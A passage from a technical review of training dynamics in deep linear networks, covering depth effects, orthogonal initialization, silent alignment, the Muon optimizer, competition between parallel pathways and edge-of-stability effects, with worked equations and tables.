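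|---|---|---|---|
| Strength 2, starting at 0.1 | 1.15 | 5 | 25 |
| Strength 1, starting at 0.2 | 1.61 | 5 | 12.5 |

The strong mode is learned first with two matrices, the two modes tie with three, and the weak mode is learned first with four. The rule "strongest first" therefore becomes less reliable as depth increases. At D = 2, a head start affects the learning time only through a logarithm, so with small weights only a very large head start can reverse the order. With ten matrices, a₀ enters to the eighth power, so a 10 per cent head start speeds up learning slightly more than doubling the mode's strength would.

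### A hundred layers on handwritten digits

If a₀ is below 1 and stays fixed as layers are added, the network starts exponentially closer to zero and learning becomes very slow. If the end-to-end strength u₀ is fixed instead, the learning time rises with depth and then falls. For s = 1 and u₀ = 0.001, half of the mode is learned at time 3.5 with two matrices and 9 with three. The time peaks at about 32 with eleven matrices and is back to 9 with 99, where each weight starts at 0.93. In the limit of infinite depth, the equation becomes τ du/dt = D u²(s − u), and the learning time shrinks towards zero as 1/D.

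That limit assumes infinitely small steps. With finite steps, gradient descent becomes unstable unless the learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/D, because the steepest curvature near the solution is D s^(2−2/D). The smaller learning rate cancels the factor D in the equation. Saxe and colleagues concluded that the number of steps approaches a finite limit as depth grows, with a delay of about s/u₀ relative to a network with one hidden layer.

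A finite training time can still be long. For s = 1, going from 0.001 to 0.999 takes about 70 times as many steps at infinite depth as with one hidden layer. If u₀ is 0.1, it takes only about twice as many. A very deep chain therefore trains quickly only if its modes are already fairly strong at the start.

Saxe and colleagues tested the prediction on the MNIST digits. They trained linear networks of fifteen depths, from 3 to 100 layers of units (2 to 99 weight matrices), with 1,000 units in each hidden layer and decoupled starting weights at u₀ = 0.001. For each depth, they tried twenty learning rates and kept the fastest, measuring learning time as the number of steps until the error fell below a fixed threshold near the end of learning. As predicted, the learning time levelled off as depth grew, and the best learning rate fell roughly as 1/D.

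Two details limit the result's practical implications. The experiments measured learning time in steps, and each step through 99 matrices takes far more computation than a step through two. They also used decoupled starting weights, and choosing these requires already knowing the answer to the task.

### Why orthogonal weights avoid the slowdown

In practice, the initial weights have to be random or come from a procedure that takes little computation. One common choice draws every entry of an N by N matrix independently from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1/N. Such a matrix preserves the length of a vector on average, so signals should neither explode nor vanish. But learning time still grew with depth when Saxe and colleagues initialized their MNIST networks this way.

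They then used random orthogonal matrices as the initial weights. These matrices rotate or reflect a vector and preserve its length exactly. Learning time no longer depended on depth. The curve was indistinguishable from that of networks given greedy pretraining, a popular remedy at the time in which each layer in turn first learned to reconstruct its own input. Both kinds of network also learned faster than those with the decoupled start, because their end-to-end strengths began near 1 instead of 0.001.

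A product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so a hundred orthogonal layers still preserve every length. A single Gaussian matrix stretches some directions and shrinks others, and these distortions compound when layers are multiplied together. Saxe and colleagues computed the singular values of such Gaussian products at a width of 1,000 and found that, as depth increased, most became vanishingly small while a few became very large. Error signals travel back through the same product, so the early layers receive almost no information about the output error in most directions. Saxe and colleagues proposed a stricter requirement, dynamical isometry, under which the network should roughly preserve length in as many directions as possible, not just on average.

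For years, the evidence that orthogonal initialization speeds up training as a whole was mostly experimental. Random orthogonal weights don't line up with the modes of the task, so the decoupled solution doesn't strictly apply. Hu, Xiao and Pennington (2020) proved the speedup in *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks*. They showed that the width that guarantees fast convergence does not depend on depth if the initial weights are orthogonal, but has to grow almost in proportion to depth if they are Gaussian. If a Gaussian network is narrower than this, then with probability at least 0.9 its error stays within 20 per cent of that of a network that outputs only zeros, for a number of steps exponential in a power of the depth.

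The Gaussian half of the proof uses the fact that numbers can average to 1 but have a product below 1, as with 1.5 and 0.5, whose product is 0.75. Similarly, each Gaussian layer preserves squared length on average, but the typical length falls over many layers. At width d, the expected length drops by a fraction of at least 0.1/d per layer, so the total shrinkage depends on the ratio of depth to width.

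Hu and colleagues also trained networks up to 700 layers deep and 1,000 units wide on synthetic data. The width a network needed to avoid getting stuck grew in proportion to depth when the initial weights were Gaussian, but was about the same at all depths when they were orthogonal.

The orthogonal half of the proof is of limited use for studying learning order. It works by showing that the layers barely move, so every partial product stays within about 10 per cent of its original stretch, which is close to lazy training. The guaranteed speed comes from starting far from the saddle at zero, where the plateaus that separate one mode from the next begin.

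Nonlinear networks keep only some of these benefits. *Criticality and Saturation in Orthogonal Neural Networks* (Guillen and Gerken, 2026) cites earlier work showing that ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, destroy exact dynamical isometry, while sigmoid units can retain it. Guillen and Gerken derive how a finite-width network's statistics at the start of training change from layer to layer. For tanh units, these statistics stabilize at large depth when the weights are orthogonal, as earlier simulations had found, but not when they are Gaussian.

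Another approach is to keep Gaussian weights and change the architecture. In a residual network, each layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing the input. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) show in *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* that training of a linear residual network has a well-defined limit at infinite depth if each layer's output is divided by the square root of the depth before being added. The best learning rate then carries over from shallow networks to deep ones.

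### Faster progress after the plateau

Depth can also help after the plateau. Real data often have a few directions with large variance and a long tail with very little, so the error falls as a power of time instead of in a few distinct steps. Bordelon and Pehlevan predicted that this power depends on the task but not on depth. Watanabe and colleagues argue that this prediction applies a growth rule from two-layer networks to deeper ones, where it had not been checked. They prove that the power does improve with depth on hard tasks, but caution that the two analyses concern different settings.

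Their measure of difficulty is a number p. It is below 1 when much of the target depends on directions with little variance. Counting time from the end of the plateau, the error falls as

t^(−pD/(1 + p(D−1)))

when p is below 1. For p = 0.5 the exponent is 0.5 with one matrix, 0.67 with two and 0.75 with three, and it approaches 1 as depth grows. For p above 1 the exponent is p at every depth.

On a hard task, the network's overall map keeps growing as it picks up one faint direction after another. This growth speeds up learning, especially in a deeper chain, because each layer's gradient is multiplied by the other layers' weights. On an easy task, the map soon stops growing. Watanabe and colleagues saw the same steepening with depth on a regression task built from a benchmark image dataset, where p was about 0.48. In ReLU networks, depth helped late in training at p = 0.6 and gave no consistent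 advantage at p = 1.4.

Their theorem applies to gradient flow. Curvature also rises as the map grows, so actual gradient descent may need smaller steps and could lose some of the gain. They leave the analysis of finite steps to future work.

### What the last hidden layer represents

Depth affects what the hidden layers learn to represent as well as how fast they learn it. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, consider objects with two features, shape and colour. For each colour, they subtract a hidden layer's average activity for circles from its average activity for squares. The cosine of the angle between the two differences is the layer's abstraction. If the differences point in the same direction, the abstraction is 1 and the layer represents shape independently of colour. High abstraction is useful because a simple classifier trained to tell red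 squares from red circles will also work on blue ones.

In the language of modes, one pattern separates squares from circles, and an interaction pattern separates red squares and blue circles from the rest. Let ν be the variance of the hidden activity along the interaction pattern divided by its variance along the shape pattern. The abstraction is then (1 − ν)/(1 + ν). Balanced layers share the work equally, so each matrix multiplies ν by the same factor on the way from inputs to targets. At the end of training, the last hidden layer of a network with D matrices has

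ν = ν_in^(1/D) × ν_target^((D−1)/D)

If the inputs have no abstraction (ν = 1) and the targets have an abstraction of 0.9 (ν = 1/19), the last hidden layer's abstraction is 0.63 with two matrices, 0.80 with four and 0.87 with ten. Depth brings that layer's abstraction closer to that of the targets, raising it only if the targets are more abstract than the inputs and lowering it if they are less abstract.

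Here too, a network with one hidden layer learns shape well before the interaction if the shape mode is stronger overall and the weights start small. Between these two stages, the network's abstraction is close to 1, and it later falls to its final value. Yang and colleagues prove that this interval grows without limit as the starting weights shrink, so someone who stops training at a fixed time could mistake the temporary high abstraction for the final value.

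The exact solution assumes symmetric data, balanced hidden layers and a final matrix that is always optimal for the current hidden layer. The trend with depth seems to hold without these assumptions. Yang and colleagues trained small convolutional residual networks on images of coloured 3D shapes, with 20 random starts, and found that final abstraction in the last layer rose with depth. Within a network of depth 8, abstraction also rose from layer to layer.

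## Other starting weights, noisy gradients and other optimizers

The solutions so far start from small, balanced weights that already line up with the modes, and they follow the exact gradient of the error. Practical training does neither. If we keep the single linear chain and change one condition at a time, the network still learns the strongest mode first with small random weights or noisy gradients. With a large imbalance between the layers, it learns all the modes together, and with the optimizer Muon, it finishes learning the weakest mode first.

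### Random weights line up early

While the weights are small, products of three weights are negligible, and the equations for one mode in a network with one hidden layer shrink to

τ da/dt = s b

τ db/dt = s a

where a and b are the mode's lists of weights into and out of the hidden layer. As in the 32-item simulation, the sum a + b grows while the difference a − b dies away, both at the rate s/τ, so the two lists turn toward each other.

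Suppose that s = 1 and τ = 1, and that both lists start with length 0.01, at right angles to each other. At time 1 the cosine of the angle between them is already 0.96, but the network reproduces the mode at a strength of only 0.0004. It reaches half strength at about time 4.95. If the lists start ten times shorter, the cosine at time 1 is the same, but the network doesn't reach half strength until time 7.25. Smaller starting weights therefore lengthen the time between when the lists line up and when the network visibly learns the mode.

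Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, called this silent alignment. They tracked it with the neural tangent kernel, a table of how strongly a training step on one example changes the output for another. When a ReLU network with one hidden layer learned to distinguish zeros from ones in 1,000 whitened images, the kernel had aligned with the labels by about time 50, but the error didn't begin to change until around time 300. A larger residual network showed the same sequence on 100 whitened photographs, although it was trained with Adam instead of plain gradient descent.

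The effect is weaker when the inputs are correlated. Early growth follows the correlation between inputs and targets, but the best linear map also corrects for correlations among the inputs, so it generally points in another direction. The hidden layer then has to keep turning while the error falls. With three or more matrices, smaller starting weights lengthen the time to line up in the same way as the time to learn, so they no longer guarantee a wide gap between the two, although Atanasov and colleagues still saw one in their simulations.

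Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, calculated what a single step of gradient descent does to each hidden layer. Their network is very wide and has one output, which starts near zero. Let Kᵢⱼ be the similarity of inputs i and j, yⱼ the target of example j, n the number of examples and η the step size. After one step, the similarity of the two examples in hidden layer ℓ is

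Kᵢⱼ + (η²/n²) × [ℓ(ℓ+1)(2ℓ+1)/6] × fᵢfⱼ, with fᵢ = Σⱼ Kᵢⱼyⱼ

The number fᵢ is proportional to example i's component along the mode's input pattern. Two examples become more alike if their components have the same sign and less alike if the signs are opposite. The factor in square brackets is 1, 5, 14 and 30 for the first four hidden layers, so deeper layers change much more in that first step.

Early alignment does not always improve predictions. Bhandarkar and Hanin fitted the new features with ridge regression, which shrinks predictions by penalizing large weights. The alignment step multiplied the predictions from the original features by a constant of at least 1, undoing some of the shrinkage. This lowers the error on new data if the inputs vary unusually strongly along a direction that matters for the target. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, no setting beats a well-tuned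 ridge regression on the original features. With a single output there is only one mode, so these results do not apply to the order in which modes are learned.

### How much of the staircase is proved

When there are several modes, decoupling also requires the lists of different modes to be at right angles to each other. In the early equations, the angle between two modes' growing parts stays fixed.

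The exact solution in *From Lazy to Rich* covers this case for one hidden layer, whitened inputs and balanced weights. Let mᵢ be half the sum of mode i's two lists at the start, and let P be the table of products mᵢ·mⱼ. Once the differences between the lists have died away, the solution for small weights simplifies to

[ e^(−St/τ) P⁻¹ e^(−St/τ) + S⁻¹(I − e^(−2St/τ)) ]⁻¹

The diagonal entries of this matrix give the strength each mode has reached, and the off-diagonal entries give the interference. For a single mode, the matrix reduces to the sigmoid from the four-item task.

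For two modes, let c be the cosine of the angle between m₁ and m₂. As the starting weights shrink, the formula gives the strong mode the same sigmoid as if it were alone. The weak mode also follows a sigmoid, but its starting strength is multiplied by 1 − c², because it loses the part of its weights that lies along the hidden direction the strong mode already uses. Even at c = 0.5, this delays the weak mode by only 0.14τ/s. In this setting, the formula gives the whole staircase, with the modes learned in order of strength.

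Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, assumed neither whitened inputs nor balanced weights, and allowed any depth. They fixed the width, drew every initial weight independently at random, and let the overall scale of these weights go to zero. Their theorem covers the first step of the staircase. If one mode is strictly the strongest, training leaves the saddle at zero along the path that a chain with one unit per layer would take, up to a rotation of the hidden layers. It then approaches a saddle where every weight matrix has rank one.

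The theorem holds with probability 1 for networks of up to three matrices. For deeper networks, Jacot and colleagues proved only that the probability is at least one half, because they could not rule out that the network gets stuck at or near zero. They conjecture that the probability is 1 at every depth.

The rest of the staircase was also a conjecture. A proof would have to exclude paths that approach the next saddle from a direction that makes them miss its fastest exit. The numerical evidence is good. A network with four matrices and 100 units per hidden layer showed three plateaus when trained to fill in the missing entries of a 10 by 10 table of rank 3.

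*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) lists several later extensions to fully connected linear networks. Two of them, both from 2024, are narrower than the conjecture. According to *From Lazy to Rich*, Tu and colleagues treat a set of orthogonal starting weights, and Kunin and colleagues treat networks with a single output. The March 2026 paper on Muon discussed below still assumed aligned weights to prove the staircase for two matrices, citing silent alignment as the justification. For deeper chains with ordinary random weights, the evidence for the full sequence still consists of simulations and Jacot and colleagues' proof of the first step.

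### Unequal layers smooth out the stages

When one layer starts much larger than the other, the stages disappear. The difference b² − a² stays constant during training, as in the chain with two weights. Call it λ. Since u = ab, the sum a² + b² equals √(λ² + 4u²), and putting this into the product rule gives

τ du/dt = √(λ² + 4u²) (s − u)

Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval (2025), in *Intrinsic Training Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, use this equation as their simplest example of a network whose output follows a rule of its own, without reference to the separate weights. At λ = 0 it is the logistic equation. If |λ| is much larger than 2s, the square root is practically constant, and

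u(t) ≈ s(1 − e^(−|λ|t/τ))

This is the curve of a network without a hidden layer, with |λ| as an extra factor in the speed.

Solving the full equation for the four-item task, with a starting strength of 0.001 and τ = 1, shows how quickly the stages merge:

| Mode | Strength | Half learned, λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all items share | 2.65 | 1.49 | 0.42 | 0.068 |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 2.15 | 0.50 | 0.069 |
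| Each difference within a pair | 1 | 3.45 | 0.60 | 0.069 |

At λ = 1, one weight of each mode starts near 1 and the other near 0.001. The network still learns the strongest mode first, but without the plateau. At λ = 10, the modes' learning times differ only in the third decimal place.

*From Lazy to Rich* proves both limits for whole networks, under the condition that W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ equals λ times the identity matrix. A common random initialization comes close to meeting this condition in very wide networks. The exact solution also requires whitened inputs and a number of hidden units equal to the number of inputs or outputs, whichever is smaller.

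The hidden layer's final representation depends on which layer started with larger weights. The larger layer hardly changes, and the smaller one learns the structure of the task. If the first layer is smaller, the hidden layer still groups the canary with the salmon, but only weakly. In the simulations, these networks extended a new property of one item to related items, even though they were lazy by the usual measure. Networks with a larger first layer did not extend the property in this way.

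The network's shape also matters. If it has more inputs than outputs, large starting weights in the second layer make it lazy. Large starting weights in the first layer make it lazy at first and rich later, because its initial hidden features cannot express the solution and eventually have to change. If it has more outputs than inputs, the two effects swap.

An imbalance can also keep training from getting stuck. If the targets change sign after a balanced network has learned a mode, both weights shrink into the saddle and stay there, as in the unlucky start described earlier. If λ isn't zero, a and b can never both be zero, so the network passes the saddle and learns the reversed task.

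Independent random weights of equal size in both layers reach the lazy regime by the cancellation described earlier. For wide networks, Jacot and colleagues found that the boundary depends on how fast the variance of each weight shrinks as the network widens. If it shrinks faster than 1/width, training starts close to the saddle at zero and far from any solution. Slower shrinkage puts the starting point close to a solution and far from every saddle, so learning does not proceed in stages.

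### Noisy gradients keep the order

Most training uses stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, worked out what the resulting noise does to each mode. For D aligned and balanced matrices with whitened inputs, u still drifts at the gradient-flow speed. On top of this it makes random movements whose variance per unit of time is

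2β D² u^(4−4/D) (s − u)²

where β is the learning rate divided by the batch size. This formula assumes that the targets contain no errors.

The noise is zero at u = 0 and at u = s, so it cannot move the network off the saddle at zero, and it stops once the network has learned the mode. It peaks at u = s/2 for two matrices and at u = 0.625s for six, so a burst of noise along a mode is a sign that the network is partway through learning it. If the targets contain random errors, however, u keeps fluctuating around s after learning.

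Corlouer and colleagues then trained a chain of six matrices on a task with five modes, starting from small random weights. Gradient descent learned the modes from strongest to weakest, with plateaus in between. Stochastic gradient descent did the same, but each mode took longer. The random weights did not satisfy the assumptions exactly, but in networks with two and four matrices, interference between modes stayed mostly small, with a few brief peaks while the network was learning a mode.

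The equation does not explain the delay very well. With two matrices, noise along a mode lowers its typical early growth rate by a fraction βs. At the paper's default settings, a learning rate of 0.005 and one example per batch, that is half a per cent for a mode of strength 1. In one comparison, stochastic gradient descent took about 200 units of time to learn all the modes, while a simulation of the continuous equations with the same kind of noise took about 30. So most of the slowdown seems to come from something other than noise along a single mode, perhaps the finite steps.

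The published equation also contains a mistake. It includes an additional drift caused by the noise, which for two matrices pushes u away from zero at a speed of 2βs. But at zero weights the gradient of every example is zero, so there is no noise to cause a drift. The mistake does not affect the formula for the variance.

### Muon lets the weakest mode finish first

Gradient descent learns strong modes first because their gradients are larger. Muon, an optimizer used to train the language model DeepSeek-V4, removes that difference. It splits each weight matrix's update into patterns by a singular value decomposition and sets all the nonzero singular values to 1. In practice, it approximates this step and averages over recent gradients. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analysed a simplified version, spectral gradient descent, which uses the exact decomposition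 and no averaging.

For a chain of two matrices with aligned weights and whitened inputs, the singular values of the first layer's gradient are b(s − ab), one for each mode, and those of the second layer's are a(s − ab). Setting them all to 1 leaves

da/dt = 1 and db/dt = 1, until ab = s

Starting from practically zero, a = b = t, and so

u(t) = min(t², s)

This is their theorem, which they credit in large part to earlier work by Vasudeva and colleagues. Every mode climbs the same curve and gets off at its own strength, at time √s:

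| Mode | Strength | Half learned, gradient flow | Half learned, spectral | Finished, spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all items share | 2.65 | 1.49 | 1.15 | 1.63 |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 2.15 | 0.93 | 1.32 |
| Each difference within a pair | 1 | 3.45 | 0.71 | 1 |

(The two methods measure time differently, so only the order within a column means anything.)

At time 1, spectral descent has fully learned what separates the salmon from the canary. Its outputs for the salmon are 0.74 for "swims" and −0.26 for "flies", but only 0.38 for "grows", which is true of everything in the table. Gradient descent learns the shared property before the difference between the two animals. Spectral descent also has no plateaus, because its weights move at full speed even next to the saddle.

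The assumption of aligned weights is harder to defend for spectral descent than for gradient descent. Silent alignment happens because gradient descent amplifies some directions more than others, whereas spectral descent treats them equally. Dragutinović and colleagues make this point later in their paper, when they discuss attention. Still, their simulation of the linear chain, which had 100 hidden units and started from small random weights, followed the theorem closely. With finite steps, spectral descent also turns the tiny remaining error in a nearly learned mode into a full-sized step, so the mode oscillates around its target.

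The first of three small experiments on the consequences trained a convolutional network to classify handwritten digits. Each training image also contained one bright pixel whose position indicated the correct digit. The network trained with stochastic gradient descent relied on the digit alone for much longer than the one trained with Muon. When the pixel and the digit conflicted, the network trained with gradient descent mostly followed the digit, while the Muon network mostly followed the pixel. Making the pixel brighter reversed the advantage. The pixel then became the dominant feature, gradient descent learned it first, and Muon did better on images without it.

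The second experiment used a linear network with seven input sources and seven outputs that share a hidden layer. The network was trained on 14 of the 49 combinations of source and output. With stochastic gradient descent, it learned a hidden layer of rank about 4, which matches the size of the underlying task, and it also produced correct outputs for the other 35 combinations. With spectral descent, it fitted the 14 training combinations equally well but failed on the rest.

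In the third, a two-layer transformer learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. After training with stochastic gradient descent, it could also count in steps of −2 nearly as well as in steps of 2. After training with Muon, it counted poorly in steps of −2.

These experiments show that losing the order can do harm, though the tasks are tiny and two of them were designed to withhold from training combinations that only a shared solution would get right. They don't show that large language models would be better off without Muon. Dragutinović and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how to train at that scale with plain stochastic gradient descent, so the realistic alternative is Adam, which has been the default optimizer for years.

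They prove no comparable theorem for Adam. In the digit experiment, stochastic gradient descent reached a higher peak accuracy than Adam on images without the pixel, which hints that Adam also weakens the preference for strong modes. A theorem is harder to prove because Adam rescales each weight separately, so rotating the coordinates of the inputs and outputs changes its path. Gradient descent takes the same path after a rotation, and the change of coordinates that turned the table of animals and plants into separate modes relied on this.

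If each mode has its own input unit and output unit, and Adam is simplified to moving every weight at a constant speed in the direction that lowers the error, then da/dt and db/dt are again 1 and the result is again min(t², s). This shortcut doesn't work for the four-item task because every mode is spread over several units.

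## Parallel pathways that carry the same information

Every network so far has been a single chain. A network with two chains that receive the same input and add their outputs computes Ω₁x + Ω₂x, where Ω₁ and Ω₂ are each the product of one chain's weight matrices. The task has the same modes as before, but the data don't determine how much of each mode each chain carries. A mode of strength 10 can be split into 5 and 5, 10 and 0, or even 12 and −2, all with zero error. The split that gradient descent reaches depends on the depth of the chains, their starting weights and the step size.

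### How a small lead grows

Keep the whitened inputs and the decoupled, balanced weights, and give each pathway D weight matrices. Pathway 1 carries a mode with the weight a₁ in every layer, so its strength is u₁ = a₁^D, and likewise for pathway 2. Both reduce the same error, (s − u₁ − u₂)². The equations are those of a single chain, except that the pathways share the shortfall:

τ du₁/dt = D u₁^(2−2/D) (s − u₁ − u₂)

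τ du₂/dt = D u₂^(2−2/D) (s − u₁ − u₂)

Dividing one by the other removes both the shortfall and the time:

du₁/du₂ = (u₁/u₂)^(2−2/D)

With two matrices per pathway the exponent is 1. Both pathways then grow by the same percentage, and a lead of 10 per cent stays at 10 per cent. With three or more the exponent is above 1, so the larger pathway also grows by the larger percentage and pulls away. Integrating gives a quantity that stays constant during training:

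u₂^(−(1−2/D)) − u₁^(−(1−2/D))

As D grows, this approaches 1/u₂ − 1/u₁. Suppose that the pathways start at 0.010 and 0.009 and that the mode has strength 10. In the limit of large depth, the constant is 111.1 − 100 = 11.1. At the end of training the two strengths must add up to 10 and still satisfy 1/u₂ − 1/u₁ = 11.1, which leaves only 9.91 and 0.09. The same starting strengths give these final divisions at other depths:

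| Matrices per pathway | Leader | Other pathway |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.26 | 4.74 |
| 3 | 6.95 | 3.05 |
| 4 | 8.71 | 1.29 |
| 8 | 9.74 | 0.26 |
| 13 | 9.84 | 0.16 |
| Limit of large depth | 9.91 | 0.09 |

In that limit, the slower pathway can grow at most tenfold from its starting value of 0.009, however strong the mode is, because by then the faster pathway has learned the rest of the mode.

The pathways race separately to learn each mode, so in the four-item task, one pathway could learn what all items share and the other could learn the difference between animals and plants.

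The fixed ratio at two matrices depends on balanced weights. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) treats a network with two hidden units as two single-unit pathways, and finds that a pathway is more likely to take over the task if its layers start out more unequal than the other's. The earlier equation for unequal layers explains this. In an example with s = 1, both pathways start at a strength of 0.01, but one has weights of about 1 and 0.01 and the other has weights of 0.1 and 0.1. The unbalanced pathway grows quickly from the start, while the balanced one is still leaving the saddle, so they finish at strengths of 0.96 and 0.04.

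### Wide networks with random weights

The race between deep parallel chains comes from *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways* (Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice, 2022), which was motivated partly by the parallel routes in the visual systems of primates and mice. Its networks start from random weights in very wide hidden layers, rather than the small, balanced weights described above.

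A very wide random layer changes the lengths of all the relevant input patterns by nearly the same factor and keeps them nearly at right angles. In suitable units, each of the first D − 1 matrices of a pathway therefore starts with a weight of 1 for every mode. The last matrix has no reason to point at the right output pattern, so its weight starts near 0. Call the weight of the earlier layers q and that of the last layer p. Then q² − p² stays at 1 throughout training, the pathway's strength is u = p(1 + p²)^((D−1)/2), and

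τ dp/dt = (1 + p²)^((D−1)/2) × (s − total strength of all pathways)

At p = 0 the speed is s, so training does not begin at a saddle. While p is small, it grows at the same speed in both pathways, so one pathway's lead keeps its absolute size but shrinks as a percentage. This is the opposite of what happens from a small balanced start. The deeper the pathways, the sooner the factor in front makes the pathway with the larger p grow faster.

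Shi and colleagues plotted the paths of u₁ and u₂ for s = 10 at depths of 2, 3, 8 and 13 matrices, with 100 random starting points per plot. The paths bent more sharply toward one axis or the other as depth grew, and also when the starting values of p varied more. Solving their equation for starts of p = 0.1 and p = 0 gives an idea of the size of the effect:

| Matrices per pathway | Leader | Other pathway |
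|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.50 | 4.50 |
| 3 | 6.26 | 3.74 |
| 8 | 8.77 | 1.23 |
| 13 | 9.36 | 0.64 |

If the lead is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the split at 13 matrices is only about 6.3 to 3.7. In the limit of infinite width, every pathway starts at exactly p = 0, and the pathways share each mode equally at any depth. Real layers have finite width, so small random differences remain and determine which pathway takes the larger share. Shi and colleagues call this spontaneous symmetry breaking, the physics term for a symmetric system settling into an asymmetric state.

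They also derived the rule that 1/u₁ − 1/u₂ stays constant at large depth, by assuming that p and q are about equal. Balanced chains satisfy this assumption exactly. Their own starting weights satisfy it only when s is large, as they point out. A value of s = 10 is not large enough at depth 13, where a pathway that carries the whole mode ends with p = 0.74 and q = 1.24. The rule is therefore a better guide to the direction of the effect than to the final division from these starting weights.

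The simulations trained two pathways of 1,000 units per hidden layer on a larger version of the four-item task, with eight items and fifteen properties. With two matrices per pathway, where the pathways are just two halves of one hidden layer, the modes divided roughly evenly. The division was already uneven with three and four matrices, and with seven, each of the strongest modes was mostly in one pathway. The pathway a mode ended up in varied with the random seed. Networks with ReLU or tanh units followed the same trend. This is useful evidence because the derivation does not cover them, although the task was again one that a linear network can learn.

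### Holding one pathway back

If a small lead decides the race, briefly interrupting one pathway early in training should decide it too. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) tested this in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* by temporarily freezing one pathway's weights. Hubel and Wiesel's experiments on kittens inspired the test. Kittens that had one eye covered early in life permanently lost vision in that eye.

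In one set of calculations, a pathway was frozen for the first 15 of 1,000 passes through the data. The other pathway then ended up with more of the mode, and this effect grew as depth increased from 2 to 13 matrices. Freezing the same pathway from pass 100 to pass 115 made almost no difference, because by then the two pathways together had fitted the mode and left no error to reduce.

They also trained a network with four matrices per pathway on the task of Shi and colleagues. When they froze one pathway for the first 150 passes, the other learned every mode. Freezing a pathway in the middle of training affected only the weaker modes, which the network had not yet learned. In another run, they froze one pathway for the first 200 passes and permanently removed the second-strongest mode from the other. The frozen pathway later learned only that mode. This matches a 1972 experiment by Guillery,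 in which damage to part of the open eye's retina let the covered eye take over the corresponding part of vision.

Critical periods are usually explained by the brain becoming less able to form connections as it ages. Kleinman and colleagues propose competition as an alternative. Their model contains no ageing, so it shows that competition can produce a critical period without it. Experiments would be needed to find out whether this happens in kittens.

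### When one pathway is deeper

Suppose the pathways have different numbers of matrices but start with the same small strength, balanced within each pathway. As in single chains, a small strength usually grows more slowly in the deeper pathway. At u = 0.001, a pathway of three matrices grows about six times as fast as one of seven. With s = 10, the three-matrix pathway learns nearly the whole mode, while the seven-matrix pathway grows only from 0.001 to about 0.002.

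If the pathways instead start with the same weight per layer, the shallower one has a further advantage because its initial strength is greater. With a weight of 0.1 in each layer, a three-layer pathway starts with a strength of 0.001 and a seven-layer pathway with 0.0000001.

The rule that the shallower pathway wins has two exceptions. First, at a fixed starting strength, learning time in a single chain rises with depth and then falls, so a pathway of 99 matrices can beat one of 11. Second, the rule reverses under the wide random start of Shi and colleagues, where early layers begin at weight 1 and extra layers amplify the signal as soon as they grow. When both pathways start from p = 0 and s = 10, their equation gives 9.16 for the seven-matrix pathway and 0.84 for the three-matrix pathway.

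*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) lists two possible sources of an advantage besides depth: stronger correlations between inputs and targets, and weights that many pathways share.

### Large steps and the edge of stability

These results all use gradient flow. With finite steps, the largest stable learning rate near a minimum depends on the sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the error surface. If the sharpness is λ and the learning rate is η, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum along the sharpest direction by 1 − ηλ. The displacement shrinks if λ is below 2/η, but if λ is above 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last.

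In practice, the sharpness often rises to about this limit, 2/η, and hovers there, while the error jumps up and down from step to step but falls over longer periods. Researchers call this the edge of stability. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues (2025) proved that in a single linear chain, for a certain range of learning rates and small enough starting weights, the oscillations steadily remove the difference between the squares of the layers' weights. Gradient flow keeps that difference constant, so finite steps can lead to a different solution on the same error surface.

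Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, applied the idea to parallel pathways. Changing one layer's weight by a tiny amount changes the pathway's strength by u^(1−1/D) times that amount. At a solution, the sharpness for a mode is the sum of the squares of these factors over all the layers and pathways:

D × [u₁^(2−2/D) + u₂^(2−2/D) + …]

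With more than two matrices the exponent is above 1, so dividing the strength makes the sum smaller. It is smallest when all the pathways carry equal shares. With H pathways, equal sharing multiplies the sharpness of the single-pathway solution by

H^(2/D−1)

For two pathways, this factor is 1 with two matrices, 0.79 with three and 0.54 with twenty. The single-pathway solution that gradient flow approaches in deep networks is therefore the sharpest of the solutions with no negative shares, and a large enough learning rate makes it unstable.

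### Undoing the winner's lead

Kim and Lee's main runs used two pathways of twenty matrices each and a mode of strength 1, and one pathway started slightly ahead. The solution that uses only one pathway has a sharpness of 20, so it is stable only at learning rates below 0.1. The solution that shares the mode equally between the pathways has a sharpness of 10.7 and is stable up to a learning rate of about 0.187.

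At small learning rates, the leading pathway took the mode and kept it. At larger ones, training began in the same way, since the sharpness is low while the strengths are small. When the leader approached full strength, the sharpness passed 2/η and the error began to oscillate. Strength then moved from the leader to the other pathway until the sharpness came back down to 2/η. The formula gives the division at which this happens:

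| Learning rate | Leader | Other pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Practically 1 | Practically 0 |
| 0.125 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 0.187 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The transfer happens because the total strength alternates between values above and below s. A gradient descent step from above s reduces the weights of both pathways and shrinks the gap between them by some percentage, and the next step, from below s, widens the gap by about the same percentage. Shrinking the gap by 10 per cent and then widening it by 10 per cent leaves 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 of it, so the gap closes slightly with every pair of steps until the oscillations die out.

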